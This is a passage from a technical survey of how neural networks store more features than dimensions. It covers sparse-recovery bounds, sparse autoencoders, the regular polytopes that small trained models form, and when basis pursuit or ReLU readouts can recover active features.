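With ε = ½, which is enough to distinguish 0 from 1, the formula becomes 8k·ln(2n/δ). This matches the result of Ivanitskiy and colleagues without the coherence term. In the running example, it guarantees a 90% success rate for 8 active features, but guaranteeing the same rate for 40 would require 3,620 dimensions. Vompa checked the theory with 40,000 simulated inputs for each combination of settings. When failures were rare, a Gaussian approximation to the interference predicted their frequency closely.

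We can apply the same approximation to 40 active features of value 1 in 768 dimensions, with random directions as their own probes. The interference has a standard deviation of 0.23. A threshold of ½ lies 2.2 standard deviations above zero, and about 58 of the 4,056 inactive features exceed it on a typical input. Raising the threshold to 0.67 reduces the false alarms to about 6 but misses 3 active features. Keeping the 40 highest readings, as some sparse autoencoders do, correctly identifies about 36 active features. With the best linear probes, the interference falls by a tenth and the number correctly identified rises to about 38. Basis pursuit exactly recovers at least about 92% of such inputs.

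Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, determined where one-step recovery starts to work on typical inputs. They use Gaussian random directions, choose the k active features uniformly at random, and give all of them the value 1. In the limit of large k and n/k, a single threshold identifies every active feature with high probability if d is above

k·(√(2·ln k) + √(2·ln(n − k)))²

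and fails with high probability if d is below it. The first square root estimates the largest downward error among the k active features, in standard deviations. The second estimates the largest upward error among the inactive ones. The best threshold is slightly above ½, because inactive features are more numerous and produce larger extremes.

For the running example, this formula gives about 1,850 dimensions. At finite sizes, the extremes are smaller than their square-root approximations, and a correction that Li and colleagues use in their simulations lowers the estimate to about 1,190. A layer with 768 dimensions is too narrow by either estimate. The table lists the results for this layer.

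| Readout of 4,096 features in 768 dimensions | Inputs covered | Active features |
|---|---|---|
| Any directions and any probes | Every input | At most 31 |
| Imaginary frame at the Welch bound, exact test | Every input | 15 |
| Random directions, exact test | Every input | 3 or 4 |
| Imaginary frame at the Welch bound, random-support theorem | 90% of random inputs | 4 on average |
| Random directions, fixed-support theorem | 90% of random draws | 8 |
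| Random directions, sharp threshold | Typical inputs | About 18 to 27 |

The next layer often has to combine features as well as read them. Li and colleagues also studied neurons that detect whether two particular features are both active. With one such neuron for every pair, all of them are reliable only when d exceeds k·(3√(2·ln k) + √(2·ln(n − k)))². In the running example, this threshold is about 3,500 dimensions, even with the finite-size correction.

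### Why the scaling is quadratic in one theorem and linear in another

Garg and colleagues require one dictionary and one set of probes to work for every k-sparse input, including inputs whose active features all interfere with the same probe in the same direction. Vompa requires only that, for any support chosen before the directions are drawn, a random dictionary is likely to work. The support therefore cannot be chosen to exploit accidental overlaps.

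The difference is visible in the failure probability, 2n·exp(−dε²/(2k)). The factor n covers all the readings for one support. To cover every support as well, we have to multiply by their number, which is at most (en/k)ᵏ. For features of value 1, the requirement then becomes

d ≥ (2k/ε²)·(ln(2n/δ) + k·ln(en/k))

The new term makes d grow as k²·log(n/k). In the running example, the new term is 225, compared with 11 for the original logarithm. For restricted isometry, the corresponding exponent has no k in the denominator, so covering all supports takes only a multiple of k·log(n/k) dimensions. At that scale, basis pursuit can therefore be guaranteed to work for every input, while one-step readouts are guaranteed to work only for most inputs.

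A guarantee for random directions implies a weaker one for most individual dictionaries. If a random dictionary fails on each fixed support with probability at most 1%, then at least 90% of random dictionaries fail on at most 10% of supports. The theorem of Ivanitskiy and colleagues applies more directly to a single dictionary because it keeps the dictionary fixed and randomises the support.

Li and colleagues obtained both kinds of scaling for the same readout. When the support is random, their pair-detecting neurons need a number of dimensions proportional to k·log n, provided that log k is small compared with log n. When an adversary who knows the dictionary chooses the support, the number is proportional to k²·log n, because the adversary can pick features whose directions point partly towards one neuron's probe.

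On typical inputs, basis pursuit's advantage over a single threshold is also smaller than the worst-case theory suggests. Li and colleagues cite a result that basis pursuit recovers a typical nonnegative sparse vector from about 2k·ln(n/k) random measurements, which is 370 in the running example. The single threshold needs three to five times as many. When log k is negligible compared with log n, both requirements approach 2k·ln n.

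Neither kind of guarantee describes a trained network exactly. Training can set the directions according to which features occur together, so the active features are neither independent of the directions nor selected by an adversary. A one-step readout could therefore do better or worse than in the random calculation.

### Adding more steps

A sparse autoencoder can overcome the one-step limit by correcting its first estimate. Vompa built one that computes the residual, the part of the activation vector that its current features don't explain. It takes the inner products of the residual with the feature directions and uses them to update all the feature values together. It then keeps the k largest values and repeats the process. Vompa compared it with a one-step autoencoder and with one based on matching pursuit, which adds a single feature at a time. All three autoencoders used k = 32 and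 four times as many features as dimensions.

On one layer of CLIP, an image model, the one-step autoencoder explained 70.0% of the variance in the activations. Sixteen correction steps raised this to 75.8%, and 32 steps of matching pursuit raised it to 76.2%. On a layer of the language model Qwen3-4B, all the autoencoders explained about 99.9%, so Vompa also measured how much worse the model predicted text when the reconstructions replaced its activations. The one-step version increased the prediction loss by 0.100. The increase was almost the same with four correction steps, but it was 0.132 with sixteen and 0.041 with matching pursuit. Vompa attributes the contrast to a few very large feature values in the language model, which matching pursuit removes first.

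These results show that a better decoder can help, but extra steps don't always. They don't show which autoencoder found the right features, because each learned its own dictionary and the true features are unknown. A transformer could also correct its readings over several layers. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative sparse recovery, which would let a model use features packed too densely for a one-step autoencoder to read. How much language models do this is unknown.

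## The polytopes that small trained models form

Gradient descent sets the feature directions in a trained network, and the earlier results on random and mathematically constructed directions don't predict which arrangement it will reach. Elhage and colleagues trained networks small enough that they could inspect every direction, and found features at the corners of regular shapes such as triangles, pentagons and tetrahedra.

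### The experiment

Each network compresses a list x of n feature values to d numbers, h = Wx, and tries to reconstruct the list with the ReLU readout from the previous section:

x̂ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The weights are tied, meaning that the same matrix W encodes and decodes. As before, each feature is independently active with probability p and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the average over inputs of

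L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much errors on feature i count. The loss does not mention geometry, so any regular arrangement is a by-product of accurate reconstruction.

In one set of runs, the network had 5 dimensions for 20 features, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. When all the features were always active, the network represented the five most important features in separate dimensions and left out the other fifteen. A network without the ReLU does the same at every level of sparsity, because the interference from an extra feature always outweighs the benefit of representing it. With the ReLU and sparser inputs, the network stored additional features in antipodal pairs, in which two features have exactly opposite directions. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the more important ones followed as sparsity increased.

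With only two features and one dimension, the result changes abruptly between ignoring one feature and storing both in opposite directions. Shi and colleagues mention a third possibility, which Tom McGrath found by calculating the loss exactly for a network without a bias. When both features are important and often active, the network can represent them in the same direction, storing only the sum of the two features.

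To study the geometry on its own, Elhage and colleagues made all features equally important and trained networks with 400 features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. A feature's direction has length about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared lengths, ‖W‖²_F, is therefore roughly the number of represented features, and d/‖W‖²_F is roughly the average number of dimensions per represented feature. This average falls as features become sparser, but it plateaus near 1 and near ½. The plateau near ½ spans a wide range of sparsities, over which the features form antipodal pairs, with each pair sharing one dimension.

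### The share of a dimension that each feature gets

An average can hide different arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues defined a dimensionality for each feature:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ ⟨ŵᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature perpendicular to all the others has dimensionality 1. The value falls towards 0 as the feature overlaps with more of the others, and a feature the model ignores counts as 0.

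Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the same quantity capacity and write it as

Cᵢ = ⟨wᵢ, wᵢ⟩² / Σⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

Multiplying the top and bottom of Dᵢ by ‖wᵢ‖² turns one formula into the other. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the capacities of all features add up to at most d, so they can be treated as shares of the available dimensions. They also showed that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, Cᵢ is the squared correlation between the feature's value and its reading ⟨wᵢ, h⟩. In the opening example, each feature in the one-dimensional antipodal pair had a squared correlation of ½, which equals its capacity.

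For unit directions, the dimensionality is 1 divided by the sum of squared overlaps. The table gives its value for the shapes in the trained networks.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Overlaps of one feature with the others | Sum of squares, with its own 1 | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | −½ twice | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | −⅓ three times | 4/3 | 3/4 |
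| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.31 twice, −0.81 twice | 5/2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.33 twice, 0.14 twice, −0.33 once, −0.80 twice | 8/3 | 3/8 |

A square antiprism has two square faces, one turned by 45 degrees relative to the other. The table row describes the version made by twisting one face of a cube.

The dimensionality in each row is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) show in *Spectral Superposition* that this holds for every tight frame of unit directions, so dimensionality alone cannot identify a shape. For example, the eight corners of a cube also have dimensionality 3/8.

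When Elhage and colleagues plotted the dimensionality of every feature at every level of sparsity, the points gathered on lines at 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8, and at 0 for ignored features. The same values appear during training. In a run where all features ended in antipodal pairs, the dimensionality of individual features jumped from one value to another, and the loss dropped at the same moments.

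None of these shapes holds more than 8/3, or about 2.7, features per dimension. The running example has 5.3, so the average dimensionality of its features is at most 0.19, half that of the antiprism.

### Points that repel each other

Why should reconstruction produce polyhedra? If features are very sparse, almost every input that matters has just one active feature. Suppose that it is feature i, with value x, that all represented directions have length one, and that the biases are zero. The network then reconstructs feature i perfectly, and every other feature j gets the output ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩x), which should be zero. Averaged over such inputs, the loss is proportional to

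Σᵢ≠ⱼ ReLU(⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩)²

Minimising this sum means placing points on a sphere so that they stay far apart. Elhage and colleagues compare it to the Thomson problem, which is to find the lowest-energy arrangement of electrons that repel one another on a sphere. The solution is a tetrahedron for four electrons and a square antiprism for eight.

Unlike the repulsion between electrons, the repulsion between features disappears at 90 degrees. Two features at a wider angle have a negative overlap, which the ReLU removes without causing any error when only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it reduces the outputs of active features too. The networks partly compensate by lengthening the feature directions, so the corners of a trained pentagon lie slightly outside the unit circle.

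This explains why the antiprism appears and the cube does not. The two have the same total squared overlap, but the squares of the positive overlaps add up to 0.33 at a corner of the cube, which has three of ⅓, and to only 0.26 for the antiprism in the table. Twisting one face of the cube makes some of the overlap negative, and the ReLU sets that part to zero.

### Small shapes in perpendicular subspaces

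Many of the trained networks divide their 30-dimensional space into perpendicular subspaces of one, two or three dimensions and arrange the features in each as a small shape, rather than spreading them over a sphere in all 30 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this arrangement a tegum product, the geometers' name for a polytope built from smaller ones in perpendicular subspaces. For example, the triangular bipyramid, the Thomson solution for five electrons, is the tegum product of a triangle in a plane and an antipodal pair along the perpendicular axis. The plots show no line at 3/5 of a dimension per feature, the average for five features in three dimensions. The triangle's three features lie on the line at 2/3, and the pair's two features lie on the line at 1/2.

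Splitting seems wasteful, since features confined to a plane must be closer together than features free to use all 30 dimensions. Jermyn (2022), in *Toy Models and Tegum Products*, explains what the network gains in return. Suppose that we divide the dimensions and the features equally among s subspaces. Features in different subspaces don't interfere, so the number of interfering pairs falls by a factor of s. Within each subspace there are as many features per dimension as before but fewer dimensions, so the typical overlap grows by a factor of about √s. If an overlap of size ε costs ε^α, the total cost changes by a factor of roughly

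s^(α/2) / s = s^(α/2 − 1)

Splitting helps when α is below 2, because having fewer overlaps matters more than keeping them small. Above 2, large overlaps are penalized so heavily that a single shared space is better.

Jermyn's first calculation used an approximation that holds only for small overlaps. After a reader asked about it, Jermyn corrected the calculation, then computed the loss numerically for 100,000 features in 10,000 dimensions. The best number of subspaces decreased as α rose, and became one slightly above α = 2.

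At α = 2 the penalty is the total squared overlap, and splitting the features into orthogonal groups doesn't change its minimum. For example, ten features in five dimensions can form five antipodal pairs, where each feature has one overlap of −1 and eight of zero, or an equiangular tight frame, where each feature has nine overlaps of size ⅓. In both cases, each feature's squared overlaps add up to 1.

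The ReLU breaks the tie between the five pairs and the equiangular frame. With zero biases and a single active feature of value 1, the five pairs produce no error. In one version of the equiangular frame, each feature has positive overlaps with three others, so three inactive features each get an output of ⅓.

Jermyn also used the tradeoff to explain why the subspaces grow as features become sparser. When most features are active at once, every overlapping pair interferes, so the model does better with few such pairs. As features become sparser, the negative bias removes the effect of small overlaps and avoiding large ones matters most, which favours fewer, larger subspaces.

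The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda commented on Jermyn's post that, even if a network should have many perpendicular pairs, he was still puzzled about why they must come from separate subspaces. Eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart in a plane include eight perpendicular pairs, but they don't divide into perpendicular groups. Jermyn replied that separate subspaces usually give more perpendicular pairs. For 1,000 features in 100 dimensions, splitting the features evenly between two perpendicular subspaces gives 250,000 such pairs, while ten orthonormal bases at arbitrary angles to one another guarantee only 49,500. Neither claimed that this ruled out a better arrangement.

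We can fully describe the shapes in which no two directions overlap positively. Suppose a group of these directions is linearly dependent but contains no smaller dependent group. Then some combination of them with nonzero coefficients equals zero. If the coefficients had mixed signs, we could move the negative terms across the equation and get two positive combinations, of different features, that equal the same vector u. The squared length of u is the inner product of these two combinations, so it would be a sum of positive multiples of overlaps that are zero or negative. Then u would be zero, and a smaller group would be dependent, which is a contradiction. The coefficients therefore all have the same sign, and we can take them to be positive.

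The inner product of the combination with any direction outside the group is a sum of terms that are each zero or negative. The sum is zero, so every term must be zero, and the outside direction is perpendicular to the entire group. A network that stores more features than dimensions with no positive interference must therefore put each dependent group in its own subspace.

Each such group has exactly one more feature than it has dimensions. The symmetric examples are the antipodal pair, the triangle and the tetrahedron, the three shapes in the table with no positive overlaps. Pairs store two features per dimension, the most that Rankin's limit allows without positive overlaps, which may be why they appear over such a wide range of sparsities. Storing more than two features per dimension requires some positive overlaps. The pentagon and the antiprism have them, and are the only shapes in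 the table with dimensionality below ½. The argument doesn't explain why these two shapes also form in separate subspaces, for which Jermyn's tradeoff is the best available explanation.

### What full capacity implies

To find a general principle behind these shapes, Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 networks of the same kind, each with 1,024 equally important features. They used 32 widths between 16 and 512 dimensions, 50 levels of sparsity, and two random starts for each combination. In every network, the dimensionalities of the features added up to nearly d, the largest possible total. They then proved what follows when the total is exactly d.

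Let F = WWᵀ, and assume that the feature directions span the space. Because ‖wᵢ‖² is the inner product of F^½wᵢ and F^−½wᵢ, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

‖wᵢ‖⁴ ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

The sum in the denominator of the capacity formula equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so dividing by it gives Dᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. The right-hand side is the leverage of feature i, which set the limit for linear probes, and the leverages always add up to d. If the dimensionalities also add up to d, every one of these inequalities must be an equality. In the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality that happens only when the two vectors are parallel, which means that

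Fwᵢ = λwᵢ

for some number λ. Each feature direction is therefore an eigenvector of F. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are perpendicular, so the features fall into perpendicular groups, one for each eigenvalue. Within a group F simply multiplies by λ, so the group is a tight frame for its subspace. The dimensionality of each feature is then ‖wᵢ‖²/λ.

Scherlis and colleagues proved in 2022 that every matrix with full capacity splits into perpendicular blocks of this kind. Ivanov and colleagues add an eigenvalue account and evidence from many trained networks. In the sparsest runs, however, they found that total capacity fell slightly short and a few features were spread over several eigenspaces.

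The theorem doesn't require the blocks to be small. In five dimensions, five antipodal pairs of unit directions and the frame of ten equiangular directions both give F = 2I, which has a single eigenspace. Both reach full capacity, so capacity alone isn't enough to explain why training produces the pairs. Random directions also come close to full capacity without any training. In the running example, a random direction's squared overlaps with the others add up to about 5.3, so its dimensionality is about 0.158. Summed over 4,096 features, that gives about 647, or 84% of the maximum.

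### Other losses and larger networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of the structure in their catalogue of shapes seems "too elegant to be true" and is probably at least partly peculiar to the networks they studied. Later work supports their caution, because changing the loss, the size of the network or the features changes the shapes.

Even one unusual feature can change the arrangement. With five features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, training produces a regular pentagon. If one feature is active more often, the other four move away from it. If it is active less often, they move closer, until the pentagon is replaced by two antipodal pairs and the network no longer represents the fifth feature. Elhage and colleagues attributed this switch to the pentagon's loss rising above that of the two pairs. Gradient descent often gets stuck in worse arrangements in two dimensions,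 so they trained each network several times and kept the best result.

Scherlis and colleagues studied a network with a different task. Instead of reconstructing each feature, it has to compute a weighted sum of their squares, Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², and its output is ‖Wx‖² plus a constant. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared error at the best constant is

(q − 1)·Σᵢ (‖wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2·Σᵢ≠ⱼ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩²

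where q is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴. Sparse features have high kurtosis, since they are usually zero and occasionally large. Features share dimensions in this model only if q is above 3, the value for a Gaussian distribution. For features that are active with probability p and then take a random value from a range centred on zero, q is 9/(5p), so sharing requires p to be below 0.6.

In the best allocation, features share dimensions only if a little extra capacity would reduce the loss equally for each of them. A feature gets a dimension to itself if extra capacity would reduce the loss by more than this even when the feature already has a full dimension. It gets no capacity if even the first bit would reduce the loss by less. At p = 0.05, the most important feature that shares dimensions can be at most 17.5 times as important as the least important one that does.

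In this model, the features that share dimensions form one large block instead of many small shapes. Negative overlaps increase the loss as much as positive ones, and the loss depends only on the features' lengths and capacities. Five antipodal pairs therefore have exactly the same loss as ten equiangular directions, and splitting the block into smaller shapes does not lower the loss.

Scherlis and colleagues suggest that this is because the two kinds of block impose different constraints. In a single block, capacity can be divided among the features in any way, but each feature's squared length must be proportional to its capacity. Minimizing the quadratic loss requires this proportion anyway. With several small blocks, the capacities in each must add up to a whole number, but the network can scale the directions in one block without affecting the others, which seems to be useful in the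 ReLU network. The difference matters for interpreting individual neurons, because with small blocks the axes can be chosen so that each neuron responds to only a few features.

In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) kept the reconstruction task but trained networks with up to 8,192 equally important features. They gave the encoder and decoder separate weights, so the product of the two matrices replaces the Gram matrix. With 512 features, each active 4.5% of the time, every diagonal entry of this product was close to 1.29 and every bias was close to −0.18. The off-diagonal entries looked like random noise around zero.

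As the number of features grew, with p and d/n held fixed, the rows became statistically alike and no small group of overlaps dominated any of them. The interference at each output then has a nearly Gaussian distribution, and the loss depends on only three numbers: the diagonal entry, the bias and the variance of the interference. Cowsik and colleagues proved that this variance, relative to the signal, is at least

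(p/3 − p²/4)·(n/d − 1)

The first factor is the variance of one feature. The minimum gives a version of the total-overlap inequality. The product matrix reaches this minimum when it is proportional to the Gram matrix of a tight frame.

To test whether finer details matter, they built such a matrix by hand from d rows of a Hadamard matrix. Its entries, when plotted, form an intricate pattern like a Persian rug. The trained networks lack this pattern, but their loss is almost the same. The loss per feature is near p/3 when d/n is close to zero, and falls to about p²n/d, apart from logarithmic factors, once d/n is much larger than p.

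These results are hard to reconcile with Elhage and colleagues' remark that the numbers of features and dimensions hardly matter. In Cowsik and colleagues' smallest networks, which had 128 features, the diagonal entries differed noticeably when features were rare and dimensions were few. The regular shapes may therefore depend partly on few features being active at once. At p = 0.01, an input has on average four active features out of 400, or 82 out of 8,192.

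Antipodal pairs can outperform the noise-like arrangement when features are very sparse. With two features per dimension and small p, a pair produces errors only when both features are active, and each reconstruction is then wrong by the smaller of the two values. The average loss is p²/6 per feature. Gaussian interference at this density has a variance of at least about p/3 and affects every active feature, which adds at least about p²/3 to the loss, before counting errors on inactive features. Pairs therefore have at most about half the loss. Cowsik and colleagues proved their arrangement optimal only among those with Gaussian interference. If large networks do become noise-like under these conditions, training has not found the better arrangement.

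### Correlated features

All of these networks had independent features, but Elhage and colleagues also trained some in which certain features always became active together. If there was room, training placed these correlated features in perpendicular directions. With less room, it placed them side by side, so that interference between them was positive. With less still, it merged them into one direction that represented their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to end up opposite each other. In one run, two sets of three correlated features shared three dimensions and formed an octahedron, whose vertices form three opposite pairs, each with one feature from each set.

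Prieto and colleagues explain when overlap between correlated features becomes an advantage. The best linear network projects the data onto its first d principal components, the directions in which the data varies most. If the features vary almost entirely within those d dimensions, the network can reconstruct each one from the others that tend to accompany it, and the interference adds to the signal. This solution also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of its feature directions add up to d, compared with about n when each of the n features has a direction of length one. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours it.

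They demonstrated the change with 12 artificial features whose correlations form a cycle, like those of the months. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network does. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in antipodal pairs. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as pairs. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

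The networks trained on words from Wikipedia showed the same effects on a larger scale. With 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as verbs, names and sports terms. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but grew stronger again when the researchers added weight decay. In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the 12 months formed a circle in calendar order, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they usually appear with. When all 12 months appeared together, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancelled. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, so recovering them didn't require the ReLU.

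Both kinds of interference occur among words related to the Beatles. The network could hardly reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only active word. In real passages, related words improved the word's reconstruction 81% of the time, and R² on new text was above 0.5. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

Frequent words were more likely to be readable without a ReLU. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder reached an R² of 0.5 for the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. The arrangement of directions also varied between groups of words in the same network. As the number of dimensions grew, the directions for the months became perpendicular, while those for the Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

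Similar clusters and circles appear in real language models, so correlation is a plausible cause there too, but circles can also form without it. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo a fixed number, on data with uncorrelated inputs, and its representations of the numbers still formed a circle. Another network, trained to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, arranged them as a map. These networks had stored a few continuous quantities, such as the sine and cosine of an angle or a city's two coordinates, each in its own direction. A regular shape in a network's representations therefore does not by itself show that features are sharing dimensions.

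## Whether those polytopes allow recovery

Small trained networks form polytopes with so few features that we can check exactly whether each one meets the conditions for sparse recovery.

### The classical conditions

The table's column for values of either sign gives the largest k that satisfies the coherence condition k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. The spark condition, k < spark/2, gives the same number for all five shapes. The last column gives the largest k for which every input with nonnegative values can be recovered.

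| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Coherence | Spark | Active features, either sign | Active features, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 0.33 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 0.81 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

When feature values can have either sign, better packing in two or three dimensions can't guarantee recovery of more than one active feature if there are more features than dimensions, because the spark is at most d + 1. The antipodal pair doesn't guarantee recovery of even one.

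Restricted isometry gives weaker guarantees for these polytopes than coherence does. Cai and Zhang's theorem guarantees recovery of one active feature only if δ₂, which equals the coherence, is below 0.707. The triangle and the tetrahedron meet this condition, but the pentagon and the antiprism don't, even though the coherence condition guarantees recovery of one active feature for both of them.

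### A criterion for nonnegative values

Features in these networks are never negative, and the last column of the table comes from a test that uses this fact. *Thresholds for the Recovery of Sparse Solutions via L1 Minimization* (Donoho and Tanner, 2006) builds on a connection between sparse recovery and the faces of polytopes that the two published in 2005. The test applies to a polytope whose corners are the feature directions and whose interior contains the origin, as is true of all five shapes. Basis pursuit, restricted to nonnegative codes, recovers every code with up to k active features if and only if every set of k corners is linearly independent and makes up all the corners of a face, which can be a corner, an edge, a side or a higher-dimensional equivalent.

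The proof in one direction is short. If the active directions span a face, the polytope lies on one side of a flat surface that touches it only at that face. So there is a vector u with ⟨u, wᵢ⟩ = 1 for every active feature and ⟨u, wⱼ⟩ < 1 for every inactive one. Let x be the true code and let y be any other nonnegative code for the same activation h. Then

Σ yⱼ ≥ Σ yⱼ⟨u, wⱼ⟩ = ⟨u, h⟩ = Σ xᵢ

The two ends are equal only if y is zero on every inactive feature. In that case y uses the same linearly independent directions as x, so y = x. The true code therefore has a smaller sum than any other, and basis pursuit finds it.

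Conversely, if the active directions don't span a face, their average lies either inside the polytope or on a larger face. We can then write the same point using at least one inactive direction without increasing the sum of the coefficients, so basis pursuit isn't guaranteed to return the true code.

Any two corners of a triangle share an edge, so recovery works for k = 2 active features. All three corners span the whole triangle, which contains the origin, so k = 3 fails. For the same reason, the tetrahedron allows three active features but not four. The pentagon and the antiprism each have pairs of corners that share no edge, so both allow only one. The antipodal pair is a line segment whose only proper faces are its two ends, so it also allows only one.

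In two and three dimensions, only the triangle and the tetrahedron, regular or not, allow more than one active feature. A polygon in which every two corners share an edge must be a triangle. By Euler's formula, a three-dimensional polytope with n corners has at most 3n − 6 edges, and its corners form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If every pair shares an edge, then n(n − 1)/2 ≤ 3n − 6, which rearranges to (n − 3)(n − 4) ≤ 0, so the polytope has four corners.

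This obstacle comes from the low dimension of the shapes, and it disappears in higher dimensions. With more than d + 1 corners, the largest possible k is d/2, rounded down, and some arrangements reach it. For d = 768, take 4,096 equally spaced angles t and give each one the direction

w(t) = (cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 384t, sin 384t)/√384

If up to 384 features are active, at angles t₁, t₂ and so on, the product of the factors 1 − cos(t − tᵢ) is zero at those angles and positive everywhere else. It expands into a positive constant minus a weighted sum of the coordinates of w(t). Dividing the weights by that constant gives the vector u used in the proof. Basis pursuit therefore recovers every nonnegative code with up to 384 active features, even though neighbouring directions overlap by 0.94. The pentagon is the same construction with five angles and only the first two coordinates.

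So recovery does not require low coherence either. This dictionary would still be a poor choice in practice, because neighbouring directions are so close together that a little noise could make one code look like another.

### What collisions look like

In the triangle, adding the same amount to all three feature values leaves the activation unchanged. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the three directions for red, green and blue. A salmon with values (1, ⅔, ⅔) and a dark red with values (⅓, 0, 0) give the same activation vector. If at most two of the primary colours can be present, that vector must represent dark red. Salmon and white need all three, so their activations would be decoded as other colours.

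In the pentagon, two active features are enough for a collision. Two features that don't share an edge have directions 72 degrees to either side of a third feature's direction. If both have value 1, they add up to 2·cos 72° = 0.618 times that third direction, which is the same activation the third feature would produce alone at a value of 0.618. Reading each feature with its own direction then gives 0.618 for the inactive third feature and only 0.19 for each of the two active ones.

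The antiprism has two kinds of collision. In the first, the two pairs of opposite corners of a square face have the same sum, so activating either pair at value 1 gives the same vector. Basis pursuit can't distinguish the pairs because the values in both codes sum to 2. In the second, two features at value 1 that lie on different square faces and don't share an edge give the same vector as the two features between them at value 0.414.

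In all these cases the colliding codes have few active features, so the limits in the last column of the table apply to any decoder, not just basis pursuit. For example, no decoder can recover two arbitrary features from a pentagon.

When features are either 0 or 1, a ReLU readout is as good as basis pursuit at identifying which features are active on these shapes, though it doesn't always return their correct values. The exact test for the ReLU readout gives the same five numbers as the last column. With a suitable threshold for each shape, one ReLU step identifies the active features whenever their directions span a face.

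### Many small shapes in one layer

The trained networks combine many such shapes into a tegum product, also called a free sum. Garber (2021) states in *On combinatorics of Voronoi polytopes for perturbations of the dual root lattices* that each proper face of such a product is the convex hull of one proper face, possibly empty, from each block. A support is therefore safe if, within every block, the active features span a proper face of that block's shape.

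Garber's examples include two arrangements that also make sense as feature directions. Three equilateral triangles in perpendicular planes hold nine features in six dimensions. Every two corners share an edge, so any two active features are recoverable, even when both belong to the same triangle. Eight antipodal pairs hold 16 features in eight dimensions. Each corner shares an edge with every other corner except its opposite, and two opposite features cancel.

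Adding blocks does not raise the number of active features for which recovery is guaranteed, because all the active features may fall in the same block. A layer built from antipodal pairs guarantees recovery only when at most one feature is active, whether the layer has 30 dimensions or 12,288. Triangles guarantee recovery of up to two active features, and tetrahedra up to three.

Typical inputs are less demanding. Suppose that d dimensions hold d antipodal pairs, and choose k of the 2d features at random, one at a time. After choosing i features from different pairs, we have 2d − i features left, and i of them are opposite to one already chosen. The next choice avoids a collision with probability 1 − i/(2d − i). Multiplying these probabilities for i from 0 to k − 1 gives

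Pr(no collision) ≈ exp(−k²/(4d))

The exponent is small only if k is well below a constant times √d. So with antipodal pairs, the number of active features is limited to the order of √d even for typical inputs, if recovery means getting every feature right. In 768 dimensions, with 1,536 features, about 59% of inputs with 40 active features have no collisions, compared with about 3% of inputs with 100. The share stays at 99% only if at most six features are active.

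A triangle fails only when all three of its features are active, so k can grow almost as fast as d^(2/3) before failures become common. For tetrahedra the exponent is ¾. Pentagons and antiprisms fail whenever two features without a common edge are active, so they scale like pairs, but with worse constants. The table compares copies of each shape filling 768 dimensions with random directions, using the thresholds described below.

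| Arrangement in 768 dimensions | Features | Active features safe on every nonnegative input | Inputs recovered with 40 random active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedra | 1,024 | 3 | 99.95% |
| Triangles | 1,152 | 2 | 98.5% |
| Antipodal pairs | 1,536 | 1 | 59% |
| Pentagons | 1,920 | 1 | 44% |
| Square antiprisms | 2,048 | 1 | 32% |
| Random directions | 1,536 | about 102 | nearly all |
| Random directions | 4,096 | about 58 | nearly all |

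None of the shapes can hold the 4,096 features of the running example. They also compare badly with the 1,536 coordinate axes and scaled Hadamard columns, for which basis pursuit recovers any 25 active features of either sign.

### Thresholds for random directions

The last two rows of the table come from Donoho and Tanner, who calculated how many active features basis pursuit can recover when a random projection maps n feature values to d numbers. Their strong threshold applies to a single random dictionary and every code, and their weak threshold applies to all but a tiny share of codes. Each threshold is a fraction of d, in the limit as n grows with d/n fixed, and the table gives both for three values of d/n. The same thresholds hold for directions with independent Gaussian entries.

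| d/n | Every code, either sign | Every code, nonnegative | Most codes, either sign | Most codes, nonnegative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.188 | 0.241 |
| 0.25 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.266 | 0.365 |
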